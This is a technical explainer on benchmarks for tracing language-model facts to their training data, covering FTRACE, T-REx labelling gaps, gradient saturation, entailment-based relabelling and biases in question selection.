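One caveat Akyürek and colleagues give about this approach is that "knowing" has no sharp boundary. It is unclear, for example, whether a model knows a fact if it produces the right answer with a probability of 10%. The filter counts a fact as known only if the right answer ranks in the model's top three.

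The wording of the question also matters. Petroni and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if it can fill the gap in a sentence that expresses that fact, so a model might fail LAMA's wording of a question and pass another.

The benchmark's format may also have lowered mT5's accuracy at first. mT5 was pretrained on texts with several gaps each, while the benchmark's examples have one, and it tended to keep generating after the first answer. Akyürek and colleagues cut off the extra output, but part of the rise in accuracy could still come from practice with the format. If so, mT5 had already encoded some of the "novel" facts but could not yet produce them as answers.

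The other caveat is that a model can infer some facts from others, as with Carleton College and Minnesota. It could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu, but a method that correctly identified this sentence as the source would lose points.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), who introduced the attribution method TRAK, note that a model could work out which country has the largest pyramid from two sentences, "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt", neither of which would be labelled as support.

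How often this happens is unclear. In the preprint, Akyürek and colleagues report that most of the wrong results they inspected had no such connection to the fact, but they give no count. Typically the text had the right relation but the wrong subject and object. To rule out both problems, they built a second dataset, FTRACE-Synth, from invented facts.

### Saturation

The filter also addresses saturation, a problem specific to gradient-based methods. As a model becomes confident in an answer, the gradient for that answer shrinks towards zero, which leaves the method little signal.

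We can see why from the loss. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, which we assume is a single token for simplicity. The usual training loss is L = −log p. The model computes p from raw scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. The derivative of L with respect to the right token's score is −(1 − p). The derivative with respect to each wrong token's score is that token's probability, and these probabilities add up to 1 − p. All of these derivatives therefore approach zero as p approaches 1.

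Yu and colleagues write the same result for the model's parameters:

∇L = (1 − p) ∇L_odds, where L_odds = −log[p / (1 − p)]

The second loss measures the odds of the right answer. Its gradient with respect to the raw scores has a length between 1 and √2 however confident the model is, so the factor 1 − p accounts for the shrinkage.

The dot product of two gradients contains this factor twice, once for the query and once for the training text. If the model gives both answers a probability of 0.2, the factors multiply to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. At a probability of 0.99, they multiply to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is 6,400 times smaller.

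If mT5 can already predict a fact when fine-tuning begins, its gradient for the query stays close to zero throughout, which leaves TracIn almost nothing to compare. No ranking of the fine-tuning sentences could be right anyway, because mT5 did not learn the fact from them. The filter is therefore based on what mT5 could predict before fine-tuning.

Dividing by the gradients' lengths, as TracIn does in this benchmark, solves only part of the problem. For a one-token answer, the factor 1 − p appears in both the dot product and the length, so it cancels, but according to the preprint, what remains may be uninformative noise. When the hidden words span several tokens, those the model predicts with high probability contribute less to the total gradient than those it predicts with low probability, and dividing by the overall length does not correct that imbalance.

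The filter does not address saturation later in fine-tuning, when the model has learned the fact. For TracIn, Akyürek and colleagues used checkpoints from steps 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 of the 60,000 fine-tuning steps, to favour the parts of training where the loss fell most.

### The 2022 results

Akyürek and colleagues tested the methods on three random samples of 200 queries that had passed the filter. They used the gradients and activations of the fine-tuned model, and then those of mT5 during pretraining. The scores are percentages:

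| Method | MRR, fine-tuned | MRR, pretrained | Recall@10, fine-tuned | Recall@10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any text with the right answer | 14.50 | 14.50 | 10.32 | 10.32 |
| BM25 | 77.55 | 77.55 | 60.89 | 60.89 |
| TracIn | 48.56 | 62.38 | 56.02 | 57.54 |
| Embeddings | 64.29 | 60.59 | 57.89 | 54.91 |
| TracIn and embeddings combined | 58.52 | 67.66 | 61.72 | 61.59 |

BM25 had the highest MRR by about ten points, partly because queries and sentences share names. It ran with default settings, while Akyürek and colleagues chose the best layers and settings for the other methods. On Recall@10, the combined method scored slightly higher than BM25, but the difference was smaller than the variation between samples.

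Recall@10 here is the share of a query's supports that rank in the top ten, as the BM25 row confirms. If one support in the top ten were enough for full recall, a recall of 60.89% would limit the MRR to about 64%, but BM25 reached 77.55%.

The average of 83 supports per query is misleading. If a query has 40 supporting sentences, even a perfect method can fit only a quarter of them into its top ten. BM25 found 61% on average, so many queries must have far fewer than 83 supports, and a few must have very many.

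BM25 had a similar lead in later tests. Park and colleagues used mT5-small and found an MRR of 0.77 for BM25, 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn. They caution that these figures can't be compared with the original ones because the models differ.

*DATE-LM* adapted the questions for newer models that predict text from left to right. BM25's MRR ranged from 0.680 to 0.850 depending on the model. BM25 does not use the model to compute its scores, so something else in the set-up must have varied. The best gradient-based method reached an MRR of 0.350 for Pythia-1b, the smallest of these models.

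### Why did TracIn do better on the pretrained model?

TracIn scored 62.38% with the pretrained model and 48.56% with the fine-tuned one. We would expect the reverse, because only the fine-tuned model had trained on the masked examples. For the pretrained model, TracIn can only estimate how much an example *would* have helped.

The preprint suggests saturation as a possible explanation. The pretrained scores come from steps 5,100, 10,200 and 15,300 of 80,000, when mT5 had probably learned few of the facts. The fine-tuned model had completed pretraining, so its gradients may have been weaker.

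Other results from Akyürek and colleagues don't fit this explanation well. If saturation built up during fine-tuning, TracIn should do worse with later versions of the model. Its MRR stayed essentially flat, at 49.07% for step 5,000, 47.30% for step 10,000 and 48.69% for step 30,000.

Akyürek and colleagues also tested facts that mT5 had learned during pretraining. Saturation should hurt the fine-tuned model most on these, because it had learned them before fine-tuning began. Instead, TracIn scored 64.18% with the fine-tuned model and 54.45% with the pretrained one. They warn against comparing the two groups of facts, since those learned in pretraining have 2.5 times as many labelled supports. But both models were tested on the same facts within each group, so the difference in supports doesn't explain why the models' order reversed.

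Part of the gap between the pretrained and fine-tuned scores arises because Akyürek and colleagues left out the marker that ends each answer when they computed the gradients. Including it lowered the pretrained score by about 25 points, probably because mT5 had been pretrained to predict more gaps after the first. It raised the fine-tuned score by 5.5 points, to about 54%. With the better setting for each model, the gap would shrink from 14 points to about 8.

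A breakdown of the results shows more directly where the fine-tuned model fell short. Akyürek and colleagues also computed the MRR for the first text that matches just one part of the triple. Their column headings appear to be in the wrong order, because a baseline that picks texts only by their answer scores 98% under "Subject". With the headings corrected, TracIn's scores are:

| First text with | Fine-tuned | Pretrained |
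|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 99.53 | 86.49 |
| The right relation | 88.74 | 74.99 |
| The right subject | 49.16 | 63.98 |
| The whole fact | 48.56 | 62.38 |

With the fine-tuned model, TracIn almost always put a text with the right answer first, and it was also better at finding the right relation. It did worse overall because those texts were often about the wrong subject. For the question about Mishal Husain, this would mean ranking a sentence about another BBC employee above the one that names her.

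## What happens when a sentence states a fact but is not labelled?

Missed support is a sentence that states the fact but is absent from the answer key. If a method ranks such a sentence first, the benchmark scores a correct result as a mistake. A wrong label causes the opposite error, giving a method credit for finding a sentence that does not state the fact.

Much less is known about how often T-REx misses a stated fact than about how often its labels are wrong. The annotators who checked T-REx for Elsahar and colleagues judged only alignments that the program had proposed, so their verdicts measure precision, the share of proposed alignments that are correct. A program that found only one fact per article would have scored 100% in this evaluation if all its alignments were correct. To measure recall, the share of all true alignments that the program found, someone would have to read the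 abstracts and list every fact in them. Elsahar and colleagues report no recall figure.

Akyürek and colleagues describe the sentences in T-REx as "comprehensively annotated" with the facts they express, but warn that the labels can contain errors. FTRACE treats every unlabelled sentence in the candidate pool as a wrong answer.

### Why alignments go missing

A program like the one behind T-REx can miss a true alignment for several reasons:

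- **Unlinked names.** The entity linker may overlook a name or link it to the wrong entity. Huguet Cabot and Navigli (2021), in *REBEL*, partly blame T-REx's "somewhat old" linker for its missing and faulty relations.
- **Pronouns.** T-REx links pronouns only to the main entity of an article, so it misses a fact about anyone else whom the sentence calls "he" or "she".
- **Facts spread over sentences.** One sentence may place a college in Northfield and the next may place Northfield in the United States. AllEnt and SPO need both entities in the same sentence.
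- **Paraphrase.** SPO misses unlisted wordings of a relation, and all three aligners depend on the linker to recognise an old or casual name such as "the States".
- **Facts absent from Wikidata.** No aligner can match a triple that the knowledge base lacks.

The last cause matters less for fact tracing than for training programs to extract facts. For example, *Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a Wikipedia article saying that Max Martin and Shellback produced Taylor Swift's song "I Knew You Were Trouble". Shellback's role was missing from Wikidata, so T-REx would have no triple for it, and a benchmark built on T-REx would have no question about it. Missed support arises only when the triple exists and the program fails to match it to a sentence.

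### How much did DocRED miss?

The best measurements come from DocRED, a collection of 5,053 Wikipedia documents with about 200 words each. Its builders also matched Wikidata triples to Wikipedia text, but added suggestions from a relation-extraction model and had people review the results.

Tan and colleagues looked for the facts that this process had missed. They trained three newer models on part of DocRED and used them to propose triples for the remaining documents. Two people checked each proposal, and a third settled disagreements. The 1,000 evaluation documents went through two rounds of this. Tan and colleagues also used logical rules to add triples. For example, if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A. They call the result Re-DocRED.

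| Triples per evaluation document | Average |
|---|---|
| In the original DocRED | 12.3 |
| Added by annotators | 15.7 |
| Added by logical rules | 6.7 |
| Total in Re-DocRED | 34.7 |

The original therefore contained 12.3 of the 34.7 triples and lacked about 64.6%, the figure Tan and colleagues report. Without the logical rules, which mostly restate facts in another form, the original lacked 56%.

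Even the larger total is probably incomplete. In the second round, annotators still accepted six new triples per document, and they could accept only triples that a model had proposed.

Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022) found a similar figure in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?* Two experts examined every pair of entities in 96 DocRED documents without any suggestions. Their additions and DocRED's own labels came to 3,308 facts. DocRED had labelled only 1,214 of these, so 63% were missing. Tan and colleagues later rejected 293 of the experts' additions. In one case, the experts had mistaken the years that people spent at a school for their dates of birth and death. Without the rejected facts, the missing share is still about 60%.

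DocRED's original annotators were supposed to add missing facts themselves. In these 96 documents, they added 47 and missed 2,094. To check a proposed fact, an annotator has to consider one pair of entities, but to find an unproposed one, they may have to consider every pair. Tan and colleagues calculate that a document with 20 entities and 96 possible relations requires 20 × 19 × 96 = 36,480 decisions. Reviewing their models' suggestions took about 25 decisions per document.

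These percentages don't apply directly to T-REx because they count facts per document. Huang and colleagues found that only about 20% of the missing facts, or about 420, had both entities in the same sentence. Even if all 1,214 labelled facts also fit in one sentence, DocRED's labels would miss about a quarter of the single-sentence facts (420 of 1,634). However, some of the 420 are presumably absent from Wikidata, so they could never become queries. Neither study measures the share of supporting sentences that T-REx misses for triples it already contains, which is the figure fact tracing needs.

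The omissions were also skewed toward less common relations. Relations that are common in Wikidata account for 56% of the facts in DocRED but only 45% of the missing ones. For the actor Michael Imperioli, DocRED lists him in the casts of *The Sopranos* and *Law & Order* but omits his parts in the less popular *Detroit 1-8-7* and *Mad Dogs*, even though the article mentions all four series in similar ways.

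### When does missed support change a ranking?

Let r_L be the rank of the first labelled support for a query and r_M the rank of the first missed support. The benchmark gives a reciprocal rank of 1/r_L, but with a complete answer key the score would be:

max(1/r_L, 1/r_M)

Unlabelled sentences that state the fact can therefore lower a method's MRR but never raise it. They may also change how the methods rank, depending on which sentences are unlabelled.

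Suppose two sentences in the pool state that Carleton College is in the USA. One uses the standard names for the college and the country. The other is the paraphrase "Northfield College was then one of the newest schools in the States." In this made-up example, word search ranks the standard sentence second and the paraphrase eighth. A gradient-based method ranks the paraphrase first and the standard sentence fourth.

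| Sentences in the answer key | Word search | Gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Only the standard sentence | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One of the two, at random (average) | 0.31 | 0.63 |

The gradient-based method scores higher than the other method when the answer key includes both sentences. When the key includes only the standard sentence, the gradient-based method scores lower, even though its top result is correct. When the key omits one of the two sentences at random, both methods lose 37.5% of their score on average, and the gradient-based method stays ahead.

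Random omissions are not always this harmless. They lower the score of a method that ranks one support first and the others far down more than that of a method that ranks them all fairly high. But unlike an aligner that relies on standard names, they don't systematically favour one kind of wording.

Recall computed from the labelled supports can be too high or too low as a measure of the share of all supports found. A method that puts two of four labelled supports in its top ten scores 50%. If the pool also contains four unlabelled supports and the method finds none of them, its true recall is 25%.

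FTRACE's candidate pools may contain especially many unlabelled texts that state the queried fact. For each query, Akyürek and colleagues include the 100 texts that BM25 ranks highest, to test methods against wrong answers with similar wording. Because these texts share many words with the query, they are also more likely than random ones to state the fact without being labelled.

### Did fuller labels change the order of DocRED models?

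Huang and colleagues scored five relation-extraction models on the 96 documents, first with DocRED's labels and then with their own. Scores are percentages, and F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

| Model | Precision, DocRED labels | Precision, fuller labels | F1, DocRED labels | F1, fuller labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 50.2 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 33.9 |
| GAIN | 60.0 | 81.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 |
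| SSAN | 63.1 | 84.5 | 62.2 | 44.4 |
| ATLOP | 66.3 | 90.3 | 62.5 | 44.5 |
| DocuNet | 66.9 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 44.1 |

ATLOP's predictions were wrong 33.7% of the time under DocRED's original labels but only 9.7% of the time under the fuller labels, so about 70% of its apparent errors were facts that DocRED had not labelled. F1 fell because the models found only a small part of the much longer list of facts.

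DocuNet dropped from first place to third on F1, but the top three models were within 0.4 points of each other, a difference too small to mean much on 96 documents. The two weaker models kept their places.

Tan and colleagues found that four models ranked in the same order on DocRED and Re-DocRED. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they retrained the models on the new labels and had used three of the four to help propose those labels.

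All these models were trained on the same incomplete data, so they probably miss similar facts. BM25 and gradient-based methods have much less in common, so missing labels could affect them more unequally, especially if the labelled sentences are the ones that use the most standard names.

### How the TrackStar study relabelled sentences

Chang and colleagues tried to recover some of the missed support when they prepared T-REx to test TrackStar. They kept T-REx's decisions about which abstracts state a triple, but worked out afresh which sentences within those abstracts count as support. A sentence counts if it meets either of two conditions:

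- **Annotated positions.** The positions that T-REx recorded for the subject, the relation and the object all fall inside the sentence. Pronouns such as "she" do not count as mentions, because the sentence alone would not reveal who "she" is.
- **Matching names.** The sentence contains at least one alias of the subject and one of the object, ignoring capital letters.

The name-matching condition is there because T-REx leaves many names in its abstracts unannotated. Chang and colleagues saw "a large number of false negatives" without this condition, though they give no count.

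Suppose T-REx aligns an abstract with (Carleton College, country, USA), but the linker misses "United States" in one sentence of the abstract. That sentence fails the condition on positions, but name matching recovers it if it also contains "Carleton College". A sentence that uses the college's old name, "Northfield College", counts only if the alias list includes that name.

Like distant supervision, name matching can accept a sentence that does not express the relation. The abstract as a whole must already have an alignment for the triple, which limits these errors.

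Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this step "slightly biases" the labels towards word matching. The query contains the subject's name and the answer, and the rule adds sentences that contain aliases of both. BM25 finds such sentences most easily. Chang and colleagues report no scores without the name-matching rule, so we can't tell how much of BM25's lead comes from it.

The repair also can't label supporting sentences in abstracts that T-REx didn't align with the triple. If T-REx failed to align an abstract about Northfield with the Carleton triple, no sentence in that abstract can be labelled as support, even if it states the fact plainly.

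### Labelling by entailment

C4, the web text on which Chang and colleagues trained their models, has no alignments to repair. They therefore used an entailment model to decide whether a passage supports a fact. The model is a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, and its training data included ANLI, a deliberately difficult set of entailment problems. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the passage into sentences.
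2. Take every run of three consecutive sentences as a premise, with the factual query as the hypothesis.
3. Use the model to score how strongly each premise supports the hypothesis.
4. Give the passage its highest score, and count it as support if that score is at least 0.50.

If w_i is the i-th run of sentences and E is the model's score, a passage supports the query q when:

max E(w_i, q) ≥ 0.50, over all i

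The three-sentence window helps with pronouns and with facts spread over neighbouring sentences. It also detects paraphrases that name matching would miss. But taking the highest score makes long passages more likely to pass by mistake. A passage of 50 sentences has 48 windows, and if each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the passage would have a 38% chance of at least one.

Chang and colleagues checked the model by hand, without knowing its verdicts. They appear to have judged 100 passages the model had marked as supporting and 100 it had marked as not supporting. They report a "false positive rate" of 13% and a "false negative rate" of 11%. In 54% of the errors, the passage implied the fact but arguably did not entail it.

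Each rate seems to be the share of one type of model verdict that was wrong. If so, 13 of the 100 passages the model marked as supporting the fact did not support it, and 11 of the 100 it marked as not supporting the fact did. That makes 24 errors, and 13 of 24 is 54%, which matches the reported share of borderline cases.

Normally, a false negative rate is the share of *truly supporting* passages that a test misses. The two rates can be far apart, depending on how many passages the model marks as supporting. Here is what the 13% and 11% would imply for 1,000 passages:

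| Passages marked as supporting | Supports found | Supports missed | Share of supports missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 435 | 55 | 11% |
| 100 | 87 | 99 | 53% |

If the model marks only one passage in ten as supporting, an 11% error rate among the rest means it misses more than half of the real support. The 11% can describe only passages like those in the sample, because across all of C4 it would imply that about 40 million of the 365 million passages support any given fact.

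### Using entailment to filter labels

Huguet Cabot and Navigli used entailment for the opposite purpose, to remove wrong labels. They built the REBEL dataset by matching Wikidata triples to Wikipedia introductions, using the links in the articles to identify entities. An entailment model then scored each triple against the text, and they kept those above 0.75. They accept that this may exclude some relations that the text entails.

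*WebIE*, a dataset of sentences from the web, uses a similar filter with a threshold of 0.7. The filter kept 2.1 million of 4.8 million triples, or 44%. Annotators then checked about 21,000 triples and accepted 92.1%. As with T-REx, this measures precision but does not show how many of the 2.7 million discarded triples were correct.

In *REDFM*, Huguet Cabot, Ngonga Ngomo and colleagues (2023) tested such a filter on Arabic and Chinese triples that people had already judged. Before filtering, 90.8% of the triples were correct. A standard entailment model raised this to 92.6% but kept only 79.1% of the correct triples, so for every 1,000 triples it removed about 35 wrong ones and 190 correct ones.

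A second model, trained partly on human judgements of triples in European languages, reached the same precision and kept 98.7% of the correct triples. It removed about 20 wrong triples and 12 correct ones per 1,000. These triples had already passed a mild entailment filter, so few errors were left to remove. A standard filter might be more worthwhile for a relation such as "shares border with", where most of AllEnt's alignments are wrong. A filter can't recover support that the aligner missed, because it only examines triples the aligner has proposed.

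### Language models as judges

A large language model can also judge directly whether a text supports a query. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses these judgments to trace facts. The method first groups the training texts by similarity, and a language model assigns keywords to each group. For each query, a program selects the groups with matching keywords, and the language model marks whether each text in them supports the query.

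On 100 FTRACE queries with a pool of 10,000 texts, FASTTRACK reached a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.69, compared with 0.49 and 0.52 for BM25. The keyword stage alone limited recall to 0.83, because texts in the groups it skipped never reached the language model.

These scores still depend on FTRACE's labels. The language model's precision falls if it finds a supporting text that T-REx missed, and its recall falls if it rejects a text that T-REx labelled wrongly.

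Chen and colleagues give examples for the query "President of the Executive Yuan is a legal term in ____", where the answer is "Taiwan". GPT-4 rejected two labelled supports:

- One text mentions Sean Chen, "the Premier of Taiwan". The premier is the president of the Executive Yuan, but GPT-4 did not make the connection. Here the knowledge base's aliases did better than the language model.
- The other is about Hsieh Tung-min, a provincial governor who became vice president. It doesn't mention the Executive Yuan or its president, and Chen and colleagues think the label is wrong. GPT-4 still loses recall for rejecting it.

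Chen and colleagues ran a second test on VitaminC, a dataset that pairs claims with Wikipedia evidence for or against them. Because some claims might have more supporting evidence than the dataset recorded, they inspected the answers to 100 queries by hand and used only those queries. FASTTRACK's recall on them was 0.98. The better labels may have helped, but the task is also different, so the comparison with FTRACE doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

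### Why judging the top results leaves recall unknown

An entailment model or a language model can judge just the top results of each method, which takes much less compute than judging the whole corpus. This is enough for some scores. To calculate a reciprocal rank, we judge results from the top down until we reach the first one that supports the fact. Recall@10, as Chang and colleagues define it, needs only the top ten, because it counts a single supporting result among them as a success.

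Missing labels can inflate a method's recall, the share of all supports that it finds, because the denominator should include supports that no method retrieved. Suppose 40 texts in a corpus state a fact and three methods together retrieve 15 of them. A method that found eight appears to have a recall of 8/15, or 53%, when its recall is really 8/40, or 20%. Reusing these judgements for a new method would also be unfair, since any support that only the new method finds would have no label.

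Judging a random sample of the remaining texts would rarely help. The T-REx pool that Chang and colleagues search has 19.6 million sentences. If 40 of them state a fact, a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.02 of those 40 on average. Sampling only sentences that name the subject would be more efficient, but it would still miss sentences that use a pronoun or an old name. The most reliable option for real facts is to read a small corpus in full, as Huang and colleagues did, which took each expert about half an hour per document.

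## Which facts make fair test questions?

A benchmark can give misleading scores if its questions are badly chosen, even when its answer key is complete. Some questions have several right answers, and a model can guess the answers to others without training on any text that states the fact. Facts also differ in how often the training data mentions them, which affects both what the model learns and what an attribution method can find.

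### Questions with several right answers

Researchers sort relations by how many subjects and objects they connect:

- **One-to-one.** Each subject has one object, and no other subject shares it. Paris is the capital of France and of no other country.
- **Many-to-one.** Each subject has one object, but many subjects share it. Carleton College is in one country, along with thousands of other colleges.
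- **Many-to-many.** A subject can have several objects, and an object several subjects. France borders Spain and Germany, which both border other countries too.

A many-to-many question such as "France shares border with ____" has several correct answers, but LAMA, the source of FTRACE's questions, treats only one as correct. *BEAR* gives the example "Germany shares a border with ____", where LAMA's answer is "Poland" and "Denmark" counts as a mistake. Petroni and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing the other valid answers before ranking the model's predictions, but that only works for answers listed in the dataset.

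In FTRACE, a many-to-many question can make a fact the model already knew look newly learned. Suppose mT5 already knows France's eight neighbours in mainland Europe and ranks them in random order. The neighbour marked as correct has a 5/8 chance of missing the top three before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning teaches the model nothing and only reshuffles the list, that neighbour then has a 1/8 chance of coming first. About 8% of such facts (5/8 × 1/8) would therefore pass the filter for newly learned facts.

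The type of relation also affects how well guessing works. Petroni and colleagues compared BERT-large with a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. The last two columns show the percentage of questions each got right:

| Relation type | Example | Relations in LAMA | Facts | Most common answer | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | capital of | 2 | 937 | 1.8 | 74.5 |
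| Many-to-one | place of birth | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many | shares border with | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0 | 24.3 |

BERT-large beat the baseline by 73 points on one-to-one relations but by only two on many-to-many relations. The comparison is a little unfair to BERT-large, because the baseline uses the answers in the test set to find the most common one.

The counts of relation types are uncertain. *BEAR* lists 34 of LAMA's 41 relations as many-to-many and none as one-to-one. The two counts are probably based on different rules for classifying relations that usually have one answer but sometimes have more, such as citizenship.

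### Guessing the most common answer

Many-to-one relations have a single right answer, but it is often easy to guess. A model that answers "USA" for every unfamiliar college will often be right. LAMA's continent relation is an extreme case. *BEAR* reports that 72% of the relation's answers are "Antarctica", because Wikidata has entries for many small islands nearby.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured how much BERT-large benefits from such imbalances. On average, the most common answer covers 22% of a LAMA relation's questions, and the top five cover 48%. Cao and colleagues built another dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but the same number of questions for each of a relation's answers. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

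The model's guesses hardly changed between the two datasets. Its five most common predictions for a relation covered 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI, even though the five most common correct answers in WIKI-UNI cover only 8%. Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, so the model saw only "____ was born in ____". For more than half of the relations, its predictions still correlated strongly (above 0.6) with its predictions when the subject was visible.

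The wording of a template can also raise a model's score without drawing on more knowledge. On questions about where people worked, BERT-large answered 11% correctly with the template "x used to work in y" but 40% with "x was born in y". The second template expresses the wrong relation, but the cities BERT-large predicts from it happen to match LAMA's answers more often.

These results come from an older and much smaller model than today's, so they don't show how often a current model guesses. But any correct guess is a problem for fact tracing. A method that ranks "Grinnell College is in the USA" first for the Carleton question may have found a real influence, but the benchmark counts that result as wrong.

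Many of FTRACE's queries share answers with other queries. Akyürek and colleagues check whether an attribution method is merely matching answers by adding 100 randomly chosen texts with the same answer as the query to each candidate pool. They do this because they had noticed that attribution methods tend to pick such texts.

A baseline that treats every text with the right answer as equally good has a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 14.5%, roughly what chance would produce. If one labelled support is shuffled among 100 other texts with the same answer, the expected reciprocal rank is about 5%, and with five supports it is about 16%.

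The low baseline shows that a method needs more than the answer word to do well on FTRACE, but not whether mT5 needed more than that to answer the question.

### How often does the training data mention a fact?

Models are better at recalling facts that appear often in their training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this by counting documents that name both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The procedure has four steps:

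1. Run DBpedia Spotlight, the entity linker that T-REx uses, over the training data, and record which documents mention each entity. This took about three weeks for 2.1 terabytes of text.
2. Link the entities in each question and its accepted answers. The most common entity among the answers becomes the answer entity.
3. From the entities in the question, choose the one that appears most often in the same documents as the answer entity.
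4. Count the documents that contain both. If there are none, drop the question, since the linker has probably made a mistake.

This is distant supervision applied to whole documents, and it has the same weakness. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 trivia questions. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some that was relevant. A co-occurrence count is therefore a rough estimate of how often the data states a fact, and it is usually too high.

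The counts still predict accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents matched, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Human annotators who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder.

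Counting documents that mention only one of the two entities predicts accuracy less well. These counts correlate with accuracy overall, but the correlation disappears for questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. A model can be trained on many documents about Dante and many about Florence without learning that Dante was born in Florence.

To test whether matching documents cause higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another after deleting every document that matched a sample of questions. The sample had 100 questions from each frequency range, and the deletions removed about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse on questions that had had many matching documents. The two models differed little on rare facts, because the first had answered few of those questions correctly. The second model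 also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain part of its drop.

### Frequency and the TrackStar results

For the facts they used to test TrackStar, Chang and colleagues counted C4 passages that contain at least one alias of each entity, without using an entity linker. They then sorted TrackStar's top ten passages for each query into four groups: those that support the fact, those that name both entities without supporting it, those that name only one entity, and those that name neither.

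For facts with 100 to 1,000 co-occurrences, close to 40% of the top passages supported the fact. Another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. These partial matches were more common for rarer facts.

Some of this pattern is unavoidable. If only three passages in C4 state a fact, at most three of the top ten results can support it, so even a perfect method would score at most 30% on this measure.

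Above 10,000 co-occurrences, the share of supporting passages fell again, even though these facts have the most supporting text and models tend to get them right most often. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model probably learned these facts early in training (saturation), and that some of the facts are faulty. One query is about which country "City" is in, and the expected answer is Finland. Every passage containing "city" and "Finland" adds to this fact's count, so a badly named entity can end up among the most frequent facts. Chang and colleagues don't measure how much each explanation contributes.

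### Guessing from a name

For rare facts, a name can be enough to suggest the answer, as with Alemayehu Shumye's death in Addis Ababa. Chang and colleagues report that TrackStar ranked a passage about a different Alemayehu first, followed by a comment thanking someone for posting the song "Addis Ababa Bete" by Alemayehu Eshete. The comment doesn't mention Shumye, but it links his first name to the city.

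Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, showed that BERT makes such guesses. Asked for the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, BERT-base correctly gives French. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, it gives Italian. To find out how much of BERT's score depends on names, Poerner and colleagues removed two kinds of questions from LAMA:

- **The answer is part of the subject's name**, as with "Apple Watch" and "Apple". This removed 12% of all the questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
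- **A person's name suggests the answer.** For each part of the name, they asked BERT to complete a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____". If the right answer was among its top three, they removed the question. This removed 58% of the questions about native languages and 56% of those about nationality.

BERT-base's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.3% with the first filter and to 20.2% with both. The remaining questions might be harder, so Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that receives a list of numbers representing the entity in place of its name. Its accuracy fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, so most of BERT's drop probably came from losing the helpful names.

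A name filter can remove fair questions. A model may have learned from a biography that Jean Marais spoke French, but the filter would still drop the question. The filter also depends on which associations BERT has, so another model might still guess some of the remaining answers from names.

Chang and colleagues don't describe a name filter in their selection. One of their queries asks whom Disneyland is named after. TrackStar's top passage for it states that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. The passage shows a pattern that a model could use to guess the answer, although it doesn't support the fact about Disneyland.

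### "Wrong" answers that are right

Some questions look as if they have one answer when they don't. Chang and colleagues give three examples in which their 8-billion-parameter model disagreed with the expected answer:

| Query | Expected answer | Model's answer | The problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricky Gervais works as | comedian | actor | He is both |
| Victoria Park is located in | Australia | United Kingdom | Both countries have a Victoria Park |
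| City is located in | Finland | United States | "City" doesn't identify a place |

The Gervais question is about one person but has two correct answers. The Victoria Park question could refer to either of two parks, each with one correct answer, because the template replaces the park's identifier with a name that both parks share.

The model got about 1,590 of the 5,415 test queries wrong by the benchmark's standard. Chang and colleagues ran TrackStar on these wrong answers and found that for about 450 of them (28.5%), at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer.

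The true number of correct answers may be higher or lower than 450. The entailment model that judged the passages makes mistakes, and a passage can match the words of an answer by accident. For "City", the top passage was about Many, a town in Louisiana that the text calls "Many city". TrackStar may also have missed passages that support other correct answers.

Chang and colleagues checked the same queries by hand when they prepared a public set of the model's errors. They removed clearly ambiguous questions and answers that didn't fit the template, such as a repeated sentence. This left 966 of 1,593, so they judged 39% unsuitable as examples of factual errors.

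These queries also count towards the main results. Chang and colleagues have each method retrieve texts that support the expected answer, whatever the model answered. For the Gervais question, retrieving a passage that calls him an actor would be a mistake, although that passage is a plausible source of the model's answer.

So for about 29% of the queries, methods are scored on tracing an answer that the model didn't give. On T-REx sentences, TrackStar's MRR was slightly higher for these queries (0.379) than for those the model answered correctly (0.358). A method can therefore score well on facts that the model hasn't learned well enough to state.

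### How the TrackStar study chose its facts

Chang and colleagues address several of these problems in how they select their facts. After matching KILT to T-REx, they apply the following rules:

| Rule | What it removes or limits |
|---|---|
| Drop facts with more than one correct object | Questions such as "France shares border with" |
| Drop nine ambiguous or noisy relations | "Part of", "has part", "instance of", "subclass of", "facet of", "is a list of", "main subject", "residence" and "located in the administrative territorial entity" |
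| Sample up to 1,000 facts from each of six frequency bands | The dominance of any one level of popularity |
| Allow at most 25 facts per band with the same relation and answer | Repeated questions such as "country: USA" |
| Allow at most 100 facts per band for any relation and for any answer | Very common relations, and answers such as "English" |
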